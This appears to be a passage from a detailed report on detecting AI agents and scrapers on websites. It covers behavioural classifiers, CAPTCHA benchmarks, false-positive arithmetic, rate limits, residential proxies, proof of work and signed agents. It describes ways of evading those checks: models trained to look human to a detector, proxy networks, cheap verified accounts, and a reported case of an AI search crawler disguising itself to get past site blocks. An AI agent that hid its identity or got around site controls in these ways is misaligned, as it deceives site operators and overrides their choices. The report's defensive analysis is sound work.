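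Network addresses have become less useful for detection in much the same way. A site can look up whether an address belongs to a home or a data centre, and whether abuse has come from it before. That was an easy way to catch scripts, whose operators rented servers and sent thousands of requests from a few addresses. An agent on a laptop uses its owner's home connection, and one person's errands produce too little traffic to stand out. Agents that run in the cloud are easier to recognise, unless the operator pays for a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through home connections.

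Pointer and typing behaviour has remained a more reliable way to detect agents. Simple scripts filled in forms instantly and clicked without moving the mouse, and the agents in the *FP-Agent* study behaved similarly. Their pointers jumped straight to each target. Some agents pasted whole passages of text, while others typed far faster and more evenly than any of the students they were compared with. Most scrolled in abrupt steps, although one scrolled further and for longer than the students. Using 50 behavioural features, the study's classifier made almost no mistakes.

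The detector's F1 score fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80 when Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. Adding the browser features raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, so fingerprints are worth collecting even though they are weak by themselves. A commercial detector constantly encounters new page layouts, so these lower scores are a better guide to how it would perform.

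Detectors also check whether signals agree with one another over a session. One of the cloud-based agents, for example, pressed the keyboard shortcuts of one operating system while its browser reported another. Scripts often failed this check because their operators disguised one property and forgot the rest. An agent in an unmodified browser disguises nothing, but its session may still show control passing from a person to the agent, such as when the person types a search and the pointer then starts jumping between links. A site that notices this has correctly detected an agent, but the session also belongs to a real customer.

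### What commercial detectors catch

In October 2026, Roundtable's Proof of Human benchmark tested five detection systems against three AI agents and two scripted bots, with about 20 trials for each pairing. Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks the browser in the background, caught none of the agents. hCaptcha caught 16%, 0% and 6% of the three agents' attempts, respectively. reCAPTCHA v3 caught 95%, 100% and 72%, but it missed a scripted bot with a disguised browser every time.

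Roundtable sells one of the five systems. It also did not measure false positives, which are people wrongly treated as bots. The catch rates are hard to interpret without them, because a system that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. The samples are also small, so a detector that missed all 20 attempts could still have a true catch rate of up to about 14%.

reCAPTCHA v3 caught capable agents but missed the disguised script, a much simpler program, so it was evidently not measuring how intelligent the software was. *Broken Gates* found that reCAPTCHA's verdict depended mostly on the account and history attached to a browser, whereas Turnstile's depended on how software controlled the browser. If Roundtable's test browsers had little history, reCAPTCHA may have been reacting to that, and a person using the same browser might also have scored badly.

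reCAPTCHA v3 had looked much weaker a year earlier, when Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* (2025) reported that it failed to detect AI agents in real browsers, using OpenAI's Operator as the example. Google may have improved the product since then, or differences between the tests may explain the results.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, also from 2025, tested five systems on 150 bot sessions each and found catch rates from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, and the two systems that relied mainly on device and network signals came last. That ordering fits the *FP-Agent* results, but hCaptcha's score was generous because Roundtable counted a session as caught whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle that the agent did not solve, and many agents refused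 to try. None of the bots had been tuned to beat a particular detector.

Wang and colleagues, who had no product to sell, tested seven agents against Cloudflare's free controls on AI bots. All but one, Manus, completed the tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognised the agent because Manus identifies itself. The free controls mainly target AI crawlers, and the result does not show how Cloudflare's paid bot management would have performed.

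### Same score, different process

Behavioural detectors mostly look at how a visitor moves, but they could also look at how a visitor makes decisions. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues tested this in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), using CogCAPTCHA30, which consists of one image CAPTCHA and 29 tasks from cognitive psychology. Each of the 30 tasks has at most ten rounds and takes less than a minute. They compared 97 people with 150 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the four authors work for Roundtable.

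People and agents did about equally well on the CAPTCHA, but they differed in the order in which they clicked tiles, how often they changed direction across the grid, and how many unnecessary tiles they selected. In another task, the Iowa Gambling Task, the player chooses repeatedly among four decks of cards, two of which pay more at first but lose more over time. The output is the player's winnings. The process includes how widely the player explores and whether they stay with a deck after a win and switch after a loss.

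Agents matched people's scores on 13 of the 30 tasks. On those 13, a classifier given only the scores had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while one given the process features averaged 0.88. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person.

Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* adds that the leading models behaved less like people than smaller models did. It attributes this to companies making models more capable without making them better simulations of humans. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks. On average, Claude's behaviour was 1.65 standard deviations from people's, compared with 1.36 for GPT-5, 1.07 for Gemini and 0.86 for Qwen 1.5B, a small open model. Claude's average was raised largely by the gambling task, where its distance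 was 3.32. On a card-sorting task, it was closer to people than Qwen was (0.48 against 0.88).

Larger open models were not consistently judged less human. The classifier judged 6.8% of runs by the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to be human, 17.4% at 7 billion, 8.6% at 14 billion and 3.4% at 32 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 18.4%. Centaur, which is just as large but was trained on more than ten million human choices in psychology experiments, reached 44%, so training data seems to matter more than size.

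Rmus and colleagues then trained open models to look more human. In one version, the models learned to predict individual human choices. In the other, they also learned to match people's averages on the features the detector measured, which gave them a kind of feedback, though not from the detector's live verdicts. The table gives the average share of runs the classifier labelled human, across five model sizes.

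| What the classifier measured | Trained on choices | Trained on features too |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted features | 42% | 66% |
| Other features of the same task | 34% | 39% |
| Features of a different task | 17% | 20% |

Roundtable concludes that the method is robust as long as the AI does not know how the detector will evaluate it. This is a large assumption, and a test that depends on it would not meet von Ahn and colleagues' 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA. Even on features that the models had not trained on, 39% of runs passed, compared with less than 8% for each of the three leading models in the original comparison. The drop on a different task is better news for defenders because they can keep introducing new tasks, although each one also takes up honest visitors' time.

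### Longer observation and harder puzzles

Cloudflare's Precursor, introduced in July 2026, assesses behaviour across a whole session instead of at one checkpoint. The *FP-Agent* study gives some reason to expect this to help. Its behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes, and the version that also used browser features did so for about one, though many people complete a sign-up form in less time.

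The delay is also a weakness, because an agent may finish its task before the detector identifies it. Longer observation means collecting more data about other visitors too. Cloudflare sells the product, and a buyer would want to know how many agents it catches and how many people it flags.

hCaptcha, which sells puzzles, argues that puzzles still work. In a post from February 2026, hCaptcha wrote that AI models continue to fail at some simple tasks that take people a few seconds, and that it expects such gaps to remain useful for years. It says that it has changed its challenges in step with the models, and that it regularly sees reductions of 70–90% in total attack volume.

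A fall in attack volume benefits the customer, but the attackers may have failed or may have moved on to an easier site. The fall is also little evidence of how the attackers who stay are faring. *Broken Gates* partly supports the company's position. Only two of the seven paid solving services in the study accepted hCaptcha puzzles, although one of them passed the harder version in every trial.

### How often a flag is right

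Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the visitors it flags. Suppose it catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, and a site receives a million visits.

| Agents' share of visits | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. In the second, there are so many more people than agents that 1% of the people outnumber 95% of the agents. If agents make up a share b of visits, and the detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of people, then:

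share of flags that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Lowering the false-positive rate makes flags much more reliable. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* advertises a detector that catches 98.8% of agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of people on the company's own benchmark. At those rates, 96% of flags would be correct if agents made up 5% of visits, and 71% if they made up 0.5%. In both cases, the site would still wrongly flag about 2,000 human visits per million total visits.

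It is hard to say which row is closer to reality. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites data from the security firm HUMAN in which traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew sharply in 2025 but remained a very small share of the total. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known signature. An agent that passes as human is therefore counted as human. The share also varies from page to page, and a sign-up form under attack may receive far more bots than the site's home page.

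False-positive rates are also uncertain, because measuring a low rate requires testing many people. The best *FP-Agent* classifier made no errors on its test data, but those data contained only about 109 human sessions, so its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, if agents made up 0.5% of visits, fewer than one in six flagged visits would come from an agent, even if the detector caught every agent.

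How much this matters depends on what the site does with a flag. An extra puzzle takes a person a few seconds, but someone who is blocked may lose their account. Sites seem cautious about blocking. PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* reports that HUMAN saw sites block nearly 9% of agent traffic in May 2026, up from 8.2% in April. Sites let most of the agents that HUMAN could identify continue.

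### Who gets flagged by mistake

False positives affect some visitors more than others. Pasted text and a pointer that does not travel between clicks were among the signals that exposed agents in the *FP-Agent* study. But someone who navigates by keyboard with a screen reader may hardly use a pointer, and someone who dictates or uses a password manager may fill a field in one go. A detector trained mostly on students using a mouse could mistake these people for software. This is an inference from the signals, and there are no good measurements of how often it happens.

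There is more evidence about puzzles, which flagged visitors often see next. *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*, from the United Nations University (UNU), cites a 2010 study in which up to half of the people given audio CAPTCHAs gave up. Those who solved one took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for a visual CAPTCHA. A blind visitor whom a passive detector wrongly flags may therefore face a puzzle they cannot solve. People with tremors struggle to hit small tiles or drag a slider, and time limits make this harder.

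Privacy tools cause a similar problem, because a visitor who conceals a signal can look much like a bot that falsifies it. In the demonstration on its home page, tiagozip's *Cap* (2026), an open-source check that websites can host themselves, gives a harder puzzle to a visitor whose extension hides part of the browser's fingerprint. It lets through two privacy-focused browsers, Brave and LibreWolf, so a detector need not penalise every attempt at privacy.

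Checking the device instead of the behaviour would exclude other people. UNU notes that systems in which Apple or Google vouches for a device leave out Linux users and people with older or custom-built machines. Passive detection reduces privacy even for people who pass. According to UNU, the French data protection authority found that reCAPTCHA used excessive personal data for purposes other than security.

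Invisible checks are also difficult to contest. Unlike someone who fails a puzzle, a person with a low score may not know they were tested. They may see only that a form does not submit, and the site's owner may have only the score to explain why.

### Why the errors may grow

One argument is that, as agents improve, sites using passive detection will have to choose between missing more agents and flagging more people. This is more careful than saying that passive detection will fail, as some people expect. The argument depends on three premises, some better supported than others.

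Imitation improves with feedback. The training experiment by Rmus and colleagues supports this for known features, and *Broken Gates* cites older research in which programs that learned from reCAPTCHA v3's scores evaded it up to 99.6% of the time. Most detection studies, however, tested agents that were not trying to hide. Wang and colleagues concluded that the agents they tested do not try to evade detection in their default form, and they expect the differences between agents and people to shrink as developers make agents more humanlike. High catch rates for today's agents are therefore weak evidence that detectors would catch an attacker who tries to evade them.

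Defenders, however, see more data than attackers. A company that protects many sites can compare millions of sessions, while an attacker may learn only whether an attempt succeeded. The defender can also change what it measures, and in the CogCAPTCHA30 experiment, imitation transferred poorly to new tasks. But more data helps only if the defender knows which sessions were human. Sessions from undetected agents end up among the examples of human behaviour, and a session that a person shares with an agent has no single correct label. Seeing more data slows the decline in detection accuracy, but it does not guarantee that defenders stay ahead.

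The last premise is that disabled and privacy-conscious people bear the errors. Consider a simple model in which a detector's scores for people and for agents follow bell curves of equal width, and the site insists on catching 95% of agents. The share of people wrongly flagged rises from 0.9% when the two averages are four standard deviations apart to 8.8% at three and 36% at two. An AUC of 0.88, the average for a CogCAPTCHA30 task, corresponds to about 1.7 standard deviations, at which the site would wrongly flag roughly half of all people. It would first flag the people whose behaviour is furthest from the human average.

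No site would accept such rates, so it would lower its detection target and let more agents in. Legitimate agents could help by signing their requests, which would let a site recognise them without analysing their behaviour. Attackers have no reason to sign, so they would remain among the unsigned visitors.

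## Rate limits when one operator can look like many visitors

A website that cannot tell an agent from a person can still limit how many requests either one makes. Rate limits apply whether or not a visitor is human, so imitating people better does not help software evade them. But each limit has to count requests by address, account or some other identifier, so software can evade it with a cheap supply of new addresses or accounts.

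### The bucket and its key

Many rate limits use an algorithm called a token bucket. Let's Encrypt's *Rate Limits* documents a working example. Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections, and it lets one network address open up to ten accounts every three hours:

1. When an address first asks for an account, the server creates a bucket for it with ten tokens.
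2. Each new account uses up one token.
3. The server adds a token every 18 minutes, up to the maximum of ten.
4. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request and states when to try again.

A token bucket's size sets the largest burst, and its refill rate sets the long-run average. A bucket of size B that refills at rate r lets through at most B + rt requests in time t. For example, if each address gets a bucket of ten tokens that refills by one every 18 minutes, an address that opens ten accounts at noon has to wait until 12:18 to open an eleventh.

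Refilling an allowance gradually is also easier on people who make mistakes. Let's Encrypt (2025) explained that most of its limits used to run over a week, so a subscriber who kept repeating one request could use up the allowance in moments and lose access for days. In 2022, a simple token bucket cut the wait for one of these limits to about 1.4 days.

The server keeps one bucket per key, which it builds from something in the request, such as the visitor's IP address, a browser cookie or an account name. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard for telling clients how much quota they have left, leaves the choice of key to the site. An operator with N keys can send up to N(B + rt) requests in time t. The site sets B and r but not N, so the strength of the limit depends on how hard it is for the operator to get another key.

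Cookies are the weakest basis for a rate limit, since a visitor can delete them and appear to be new. IP addresses are usually harder to replace, but under IPv6, the newer addressing system, one customer may control a huge block of them. Let's Encrypt therefore also caps new accounts for each "/48" block, which contains 2⁸⁰ addresses. How hard it is to get another account depends on the site's account checks.

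### Why cheap identities defeat the limit

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many separate users. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes a network in which computers know each other only through messages and no trusted authority vouches for them. There, two participants can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as each solving a hard computational puzzle within a time limit.

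Douceur proved that using puzzles to limit fake identities works badly. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for a cheap phone, a server a hundred times faster can pass as a hundred phones. Unless the network tests everyone at once, the attacker can also create any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another on the same computer. Websites can't test everyone at once because their visitors arrive at all hours.

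Having existing members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can then admit as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority to certify identities, though that authority may be implicit. A system that counts visitors by network address, for example, relies on the organisations that allocate addresses. He warned that a seemingly unrelated change, such as a proposed IPv6 privacy feature, could undermine such a system.

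A website has an easier task than Douceur's network, because it only has to make extra identities cost more than they earn.

### Ten million pages in a day

Suppose a scraper wants to copy a site's ten million pages in one day. Ignoring the initial burst, the number of addresses it needs depends on the limit as follows:

| Limit per address | Pages per address per day | Addresses needed |
|---|---|---|
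| 60 a minute | 86,400 | 116 |
| 10 a minute | 14,400 | 695 |
| 1 a minute | 1,440 | 6,945 |

If a limit is six times as strict, a scraper needs six times as many addresses to finish in the same time. A scraper that can wait 30 days needs only four addresses at the loosest limit and 24 at the middle one. A strict limit can also lock out honest readers, because a university or a mobile network may put many people behind one address. A limit of ten pages a minute, which is plenty for one reader, is very little for a lecture hall of people sharing an address.

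### Where home addresses come from

A few hundred addresses in one data centre are easy to block together, so scrapers turn to residential proxies, which relay their traffic through devices in people's homes.

The proxy operator needs code running on those devices. According to Google (2026), some smart TVs and streaming boxes come with the code already installed, and some people download an app that hides it. Apps that offer money for "unused bandwidth" are another main source of devices.

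On 28 January 2026, Google announced that it had acted to remove domains belonging to IPIDEA. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) describes IPIDEA as one of the largest residential proxy networks in the world. SecurityWeek reports that its operators offered app developers ready-made code and usually paid them per download. Once a user installed an app containing the code, the device began relaying strangers' traffic, typically without its owner's knowledge. The operators also controlled free VPN apps that enrolled devices in the same way, according to The Hacker News (2026). An enrolled device contacted one server for a list of others, then regularly checked one of those, out of about 7,400, for traffic to relay.

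Scrapers share these networks with criminals and spies. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

The action removed millions of devices from IPIDEA's network, but its effect on the market is less clear. Google observed afterwards that proxy operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. In July 2026, Google acted against another network, NetNut, which it estimated had at least two million devices, and wrote that the industry still appeared to be expanding rapidly. Google reported device numbers but not prices, and a rise in price would be better evidence that scraping had become harder.

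An operator who collects ten million pages through two million addresses takes only five pages per address. Any per-address limit low enough to catch that would be intolerable for human readers. Websites and internet providers may also flag or block legitimate traffic from the people who own the devices behind those addresses.

### What a phone-verified account costs

A site can instead require logins and count requests by account. Many platforms require a text-message code at sign-up, but vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers receive these codes and pass them to buyers.

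The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of this market. The researchers identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. A program collects the listed price and stock for each platform and country every day, and COTSI's *Methodology*, the index's own documentation, explains that the averages give more weight to offers with more stock. The university's article says that four vendors feed the index at any one time, while the documentation says five. The accompanying study in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. These are average prices for one verification in the year to July 2025:

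| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Demand also affects prices, which rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections. On both platforms, other users can see which country an account's number comes from. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no such pattern.

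A working account can cost more than the listed price because verification codes often fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since many platforms now recognise and block virtual ones.

At ten pages a minute per account, the scraper in the example needs 695 accounts. They cost $181 at the US average of $0.26 each, or about $3,400 at the Japanese price. If only 21% of verifications work and failed ones cost the same, the US total rises to about $860. None of these sums would deter a company that wanted the data.

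How quickly the site detects and closes scraping accounts after sign-up matters more. If it closes each account after 1,000 pages, the scraper needs 10,000 accounts, which cost $2,600 at the US price. If it closes them after 100 pages, the cost rises to $26,000. A phone check that looks almost worthless on its own can therefore protect a site that is good at detecting abuse.

### When every visitor is real

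User-directed agents create a different problem because their users are all real. Suppose a million people each have an agent that opens ten of a shop's pages a day, using the person's own home connection and account. The shop serves ten million pages that day, as many as the scraper took, but each address makes only ten requests, when a limit of 60 a minute would allow 86,400 a day.

If each agent opens a hundred pages to compare products more thoroughly, the load rises to about 1,160 pages a second without anyone breaking a rule. The million users are a million different people, so this is not a Sybil attack, and a credential proving that each user is a distinct person would let them all in.

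A limit of 60 requests a minute for each of a million users still allows 60 million requests a minute in total, far more than most sites could serve. A site can set an overall cap instead, but then it has to decide who waits. The draft by Polli and colleagues would help a little, because a server short of capacity could announce a lower quota and agents that respect it could slow down. It would not stop a client that ignores the quota.

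So far this is mostly a forecast, because the strain that site operators have documented comes mainly from crawlers and scrapers.

### The load on public-interest sites

Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (2025), report that bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, carried a statement that the growth came mostly from programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models.

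Bots accounted for 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia caches in centres around the world. Crawlers request everything, including obscure pages that only the main data centres can supply. If both percentages describe the same pool of traffic, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

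A rate limit that counts every request equally doesn't distinguish simple requests from complex ones. In July 2026, Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for scholarly works, began setting limits by type of request. It expected the change to affect a small number of users who send many complex requests from multiple addresses (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026).

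Small projects have fewer options. In April 2025, Baptiste, an administrator of the free router operating system OpenWrt, asked a mailing list for help. The post, *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, described days of requests from a huge number of home IP addresses, mostly in Brazil, with some requests labelled as coming from Windows 98. Baptiste found the traffic "extremely difficult to rate-limit or block" and blamed AI companies using paid proxies, but had no direct evidence of who was behind it.

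Traffic from crawlers that identify themselves has also grown quickly. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites figures showing that requests from OpenAI's GPTBot rose by 147% in the year to July 2025, and those from one of Meta's crawlers by 843%. These figures are more than a year old and leave out scrapers that hide behind home IP addresses.

In March 2026, Wikimedia began to set API rate limits according to how well it can identify a client. About a third of requests to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data, had been unidentified. Wikimedia allows 500 requests an hour from a client known only by its IP address, 1,000 from a browser that is not logged in and 10,000 from a logged-in bot. Bots approved by the volunteer community get much higher limits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) directs high-volume users to a paid service,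 Wikimedia Enterprise.

This sets low limits for keys that are easy to get and high limits for keys that are hard to get. It does not stop a scraper with enough home IP addresses. At 500 requests an hour per address, ten million requests in a day would take 834 addresses. The limits also affect volunteers. PMG (2026), a contributor to Wikimedia's image library, complained that every tool they had recommended in a 2024 talk had since become heavily rate-limited.

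### Raising the price of a request

If new identities are easy to create, a site can try to make each request use some of the visitor's resources. One way is proof of work, which makes the visitor's computer solve a puzzle before the page loads. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) gives the example of Anubis, a gate that requires SHA-256 computations. SHA-256 turns any input into a number that looks random, and in these puzzles the computer tries inputs until the result starts with a required number of zeros. Each extra binary zero doubles the expected work, but the server can check the answer with a single computation. The visitor doesn't have to click anything or hand over personal data.

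Proof of work requires every visitor to spend electricity and time solving a puzzle. Suppose a puzzle takes one second on a rented processor that costs $0.05 an hour. Solving one for each of ten million pages would take 2,778 processor-hours and cost $139. If one solution admits a browser for a thousand pages, the cost falls to 14 cents. A site could tie each solution to one IP address, but a scraper using two million addresses would still pay only about $28.

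Making the puzzle harder doesn't get around Douceur's first result, because the slowest phone must also be able to solve it, and its owner may wait ten seconds for a puzzle the scraper solves in one. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that Anubis's documentation acknowledges these limits, and concludes that proof of work should complement stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

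Proof of work protects a server's capacity better than its content. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes earlier systems in which a server set aside resources for a connection only after the client had solved a puzzle. An attacker trying to overload such a server must solve a puzzle for every connection and gets no data in return. A scraper must solve the puzzles too, but each one gets it a page that may be worth far more than a second of computing. The puzzles would hardly slow user-directed agents, because each user's laptop would solve only a few.

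Decoy pages make scraping more expensive because some of the pages collected are useless. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) cites a proposal by Zychlinski to serve AI scrapers a version of the web that only they would see. If a share d of the pages a scraper collects are decoys, each useful page costs 1/(1 − d) times as much. The cost doubles when half the pages are decoys, but it rises tenfold only when 90% are.

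The site pays to create and serve the decoys, and the scraper has the advantage if it can filter them out cheaply. The site also needs passive detection to decide who gets them, and a false positive is worse here than with a puzzle because a person who receives a decoy may read false information and never find out.

The remaining option is to charge crawlers for each page. Search engines have traditionally sent visitors to the sites they crawl, but AI companies send far fewer. Cloudflare data cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* show that by mid-2025 Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. When a crawler brings a site neither visitors nor money, the site bears the cost. Wikipedia's costs fall on its donors, who *Mining the commons* argues have been unwittingly subsidising the training of commercial AI. In November 2025, Wikipedia's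 co-founder Jimmy Wales urged AI companies to pay for Wikimedia Enterprise instead of scraping.

Charging per page works best on companies that crawl under their own names, because they can be sued and may want a reliable supply. Cloudflare strengthened sites' bargaining position in July 2025 when it began blocking AI crawlers by default. An anonymous scraper will compare the charge with the cost of getting around it. At a tenth of a cent per page, ten million pages cost $10,000, about 55 times the $181 price of enough phone-verified US accounts to scrape them. Paying the charge becomes cheaper if the site can close each account after 100 pages, because the accounts alone would then cost $26,000.

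## Signed agents and proof of personhood

A site can charge a crawler or raise its rate limit only if it knows who is sending the requests, and checking whether a visitor is human doesn't establish that. The site could instead check which operator an agent belongs to, which a signed agent proves with a cryptographic signature. It could also check whether a distinct person is behind a request, which a personhood credential proves without revealing who the person is.

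A publisher that bills AI companies for crawling needs to know who operates each crawler. A forum holding a vote needs to know that a thousand votes come from a thousand people, whatever software they used. A concert hall that limits each customer to four tickets might want both, so that it can complain to the operator about a faulty agent and check that each buyer is a different person.

### How an agent signs a request

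The leading method for signing is Web Bot Auth. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft on 1 September 2026. Sites used to identify a client by the name it gave itself, which any program can copy, or by its network address, which cloud companies share among customers and reassign.

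The draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, sets out a procedure with five main steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them but not produce them.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, normally at a fixed path on its own web domain.
3. The agent signs each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the directory, along with a creation time and an expiry time.
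4. The site fetches the directory, finds the key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
5. The site decides what to do, such as allowing the agent, limiting it, charging it or blocking it.

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major write that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A blocked operator can register another domain and start again, so signatures do nothing to prevent a Sybil attack. The protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

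Even honest operators can be impersonated. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who captures one request can reuse the signature for any other page on the site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. An agent can also reduce the risk by signing the page's path. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only delete the matching public key from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep a copy for 86,400 seconds, so a stolen key could work for up to a day after the operator deletes the public key.

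### Who signs in late 2026

Several large companies now sign or check requests, but Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* still describes the method as niche on the open web.

| Company | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs requests from ChatGPT's agent | In production |
| Amazon | Signs requests from Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents | On by default |
| Google | Signs some of its agent's requests | Experimental |
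| Meta | Signs some requests from its Muse agent and a search crawler | Apparent test since October |
| Cloudflare, Akamai, Vercel | Check signatures | In production |

Meta has not announced its test. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, saw signed requests begin around 12 October and remain relatively few at the end of the month. Segura concluded that sites still need fingerprinting to detect unsigned requests from the agent. DataDome sells fingerprinting, but Google similarly advises sites to keep checking the network addresses of its own agent and to treat signatures as a supplement.

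Payment networks adopted the idea early. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build their agent schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, on the same foundation. Rijo reports that an agent has since made the first such card payment in the Netherlands, through Mastercard and Rabobank. That payment shows that the system works but isn't evidence that many shoppers use it. Shops have a stronger reason than publishers to want signatures, because somebody has to bear the loss when a customer disputes an agent's purchase.

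A signature usually identifies a service, not its customers. Amazon's AgentCore signs with one key for the whole service, although Amazon plans to offer keys for individual customers. If a shop blocks Muse because one user abused the shop, it also blocks every other Muse user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) addresses this problem. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of the resulting tools, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take the work to standards bodies but did not name its members.

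The Hashed User ID distinguishes accounts, so someone with five accounts at the operator could still appear to be five customers. It would also reduce privacy if every site received the same ID for a given user, because the sites could then combine their records of what that person did.

### Perplexity and the cost of declaring

An operator has little reason to sign its agent's requests if sites use its name to block it. Cloudflare's accusation against the AI search company Perplexity, which Contrary Research (2025) dates to 4 August 2025, is the best-known example.

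In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues write that Cloudflare customers had blocked both of Perplexity's declared crawlers but found that Perplexity could still read their pages. To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay out, and added firewall rules against the two crawlers. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites' content when asked. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

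Cloudflare counted 20–25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared client and attributed another 3–6 million to an undeclared one. According to Cloudflare, the undeclared client identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and changed IP addresses when sites blocked it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page only when a user's question calls for it, which it considers different from crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase.

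If Perplexity is right about Browserbase, Cloudflare's figure of 3–6 million is far too high. But that error would not explain how content from the new domains reached Perplexity's answers, so the domain test is the stronger evidence. Perplexity's other argument is about what a site may refuse, and a publisher might object to an automated visit even if a person requested it. Signatures would have helped resolve the dispute over who sent the requests, but only if they identified Browserbase's customer as well as Browserbase.

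A simple model shows when hiding pays. Suppose a successful visit is worth V to the operator, and a site admits declared agents with probability a. If the agent hides, the site catches it with probability d, and getting caught costs the operator a further L in lost reputation or legal fees. Hiding pays if:

(1 − d)V − dL > aV

For example, if sites admit 70% of declared agents and catch 20% of hidden ones, an agent that hides gets in 80% of the time. Its operator is better off declaring it only if the penalty for getting caught is more than half the value of a visit.

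HUMAN found that sites blocked nearly 9% of identified agent traffic in May 2026, which suggests that a declared agent often has about a 91% chance of being admitted. At that rate, even with no penalty for being caught, hiding improves an agent's chance of getting in only if detectors miss more than 91% of undeclared agents. But this is an average, and the incentive to hide is strongest at sites that refuse agents altogether. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent did not declare itself.

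Slides on reCAPTCHA and agents from a 2025 IETF meeting gave a more optimistic view of incentives. According to the slides, users want to delegate tasks and sites want those users' business, but anti-abuse systems treat agents as "guilty by association". The claim about sites is plausible for a shop that earns money from each sale, but less so for a publisher whose income depends on people seeing advertisements.

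### One credential per person

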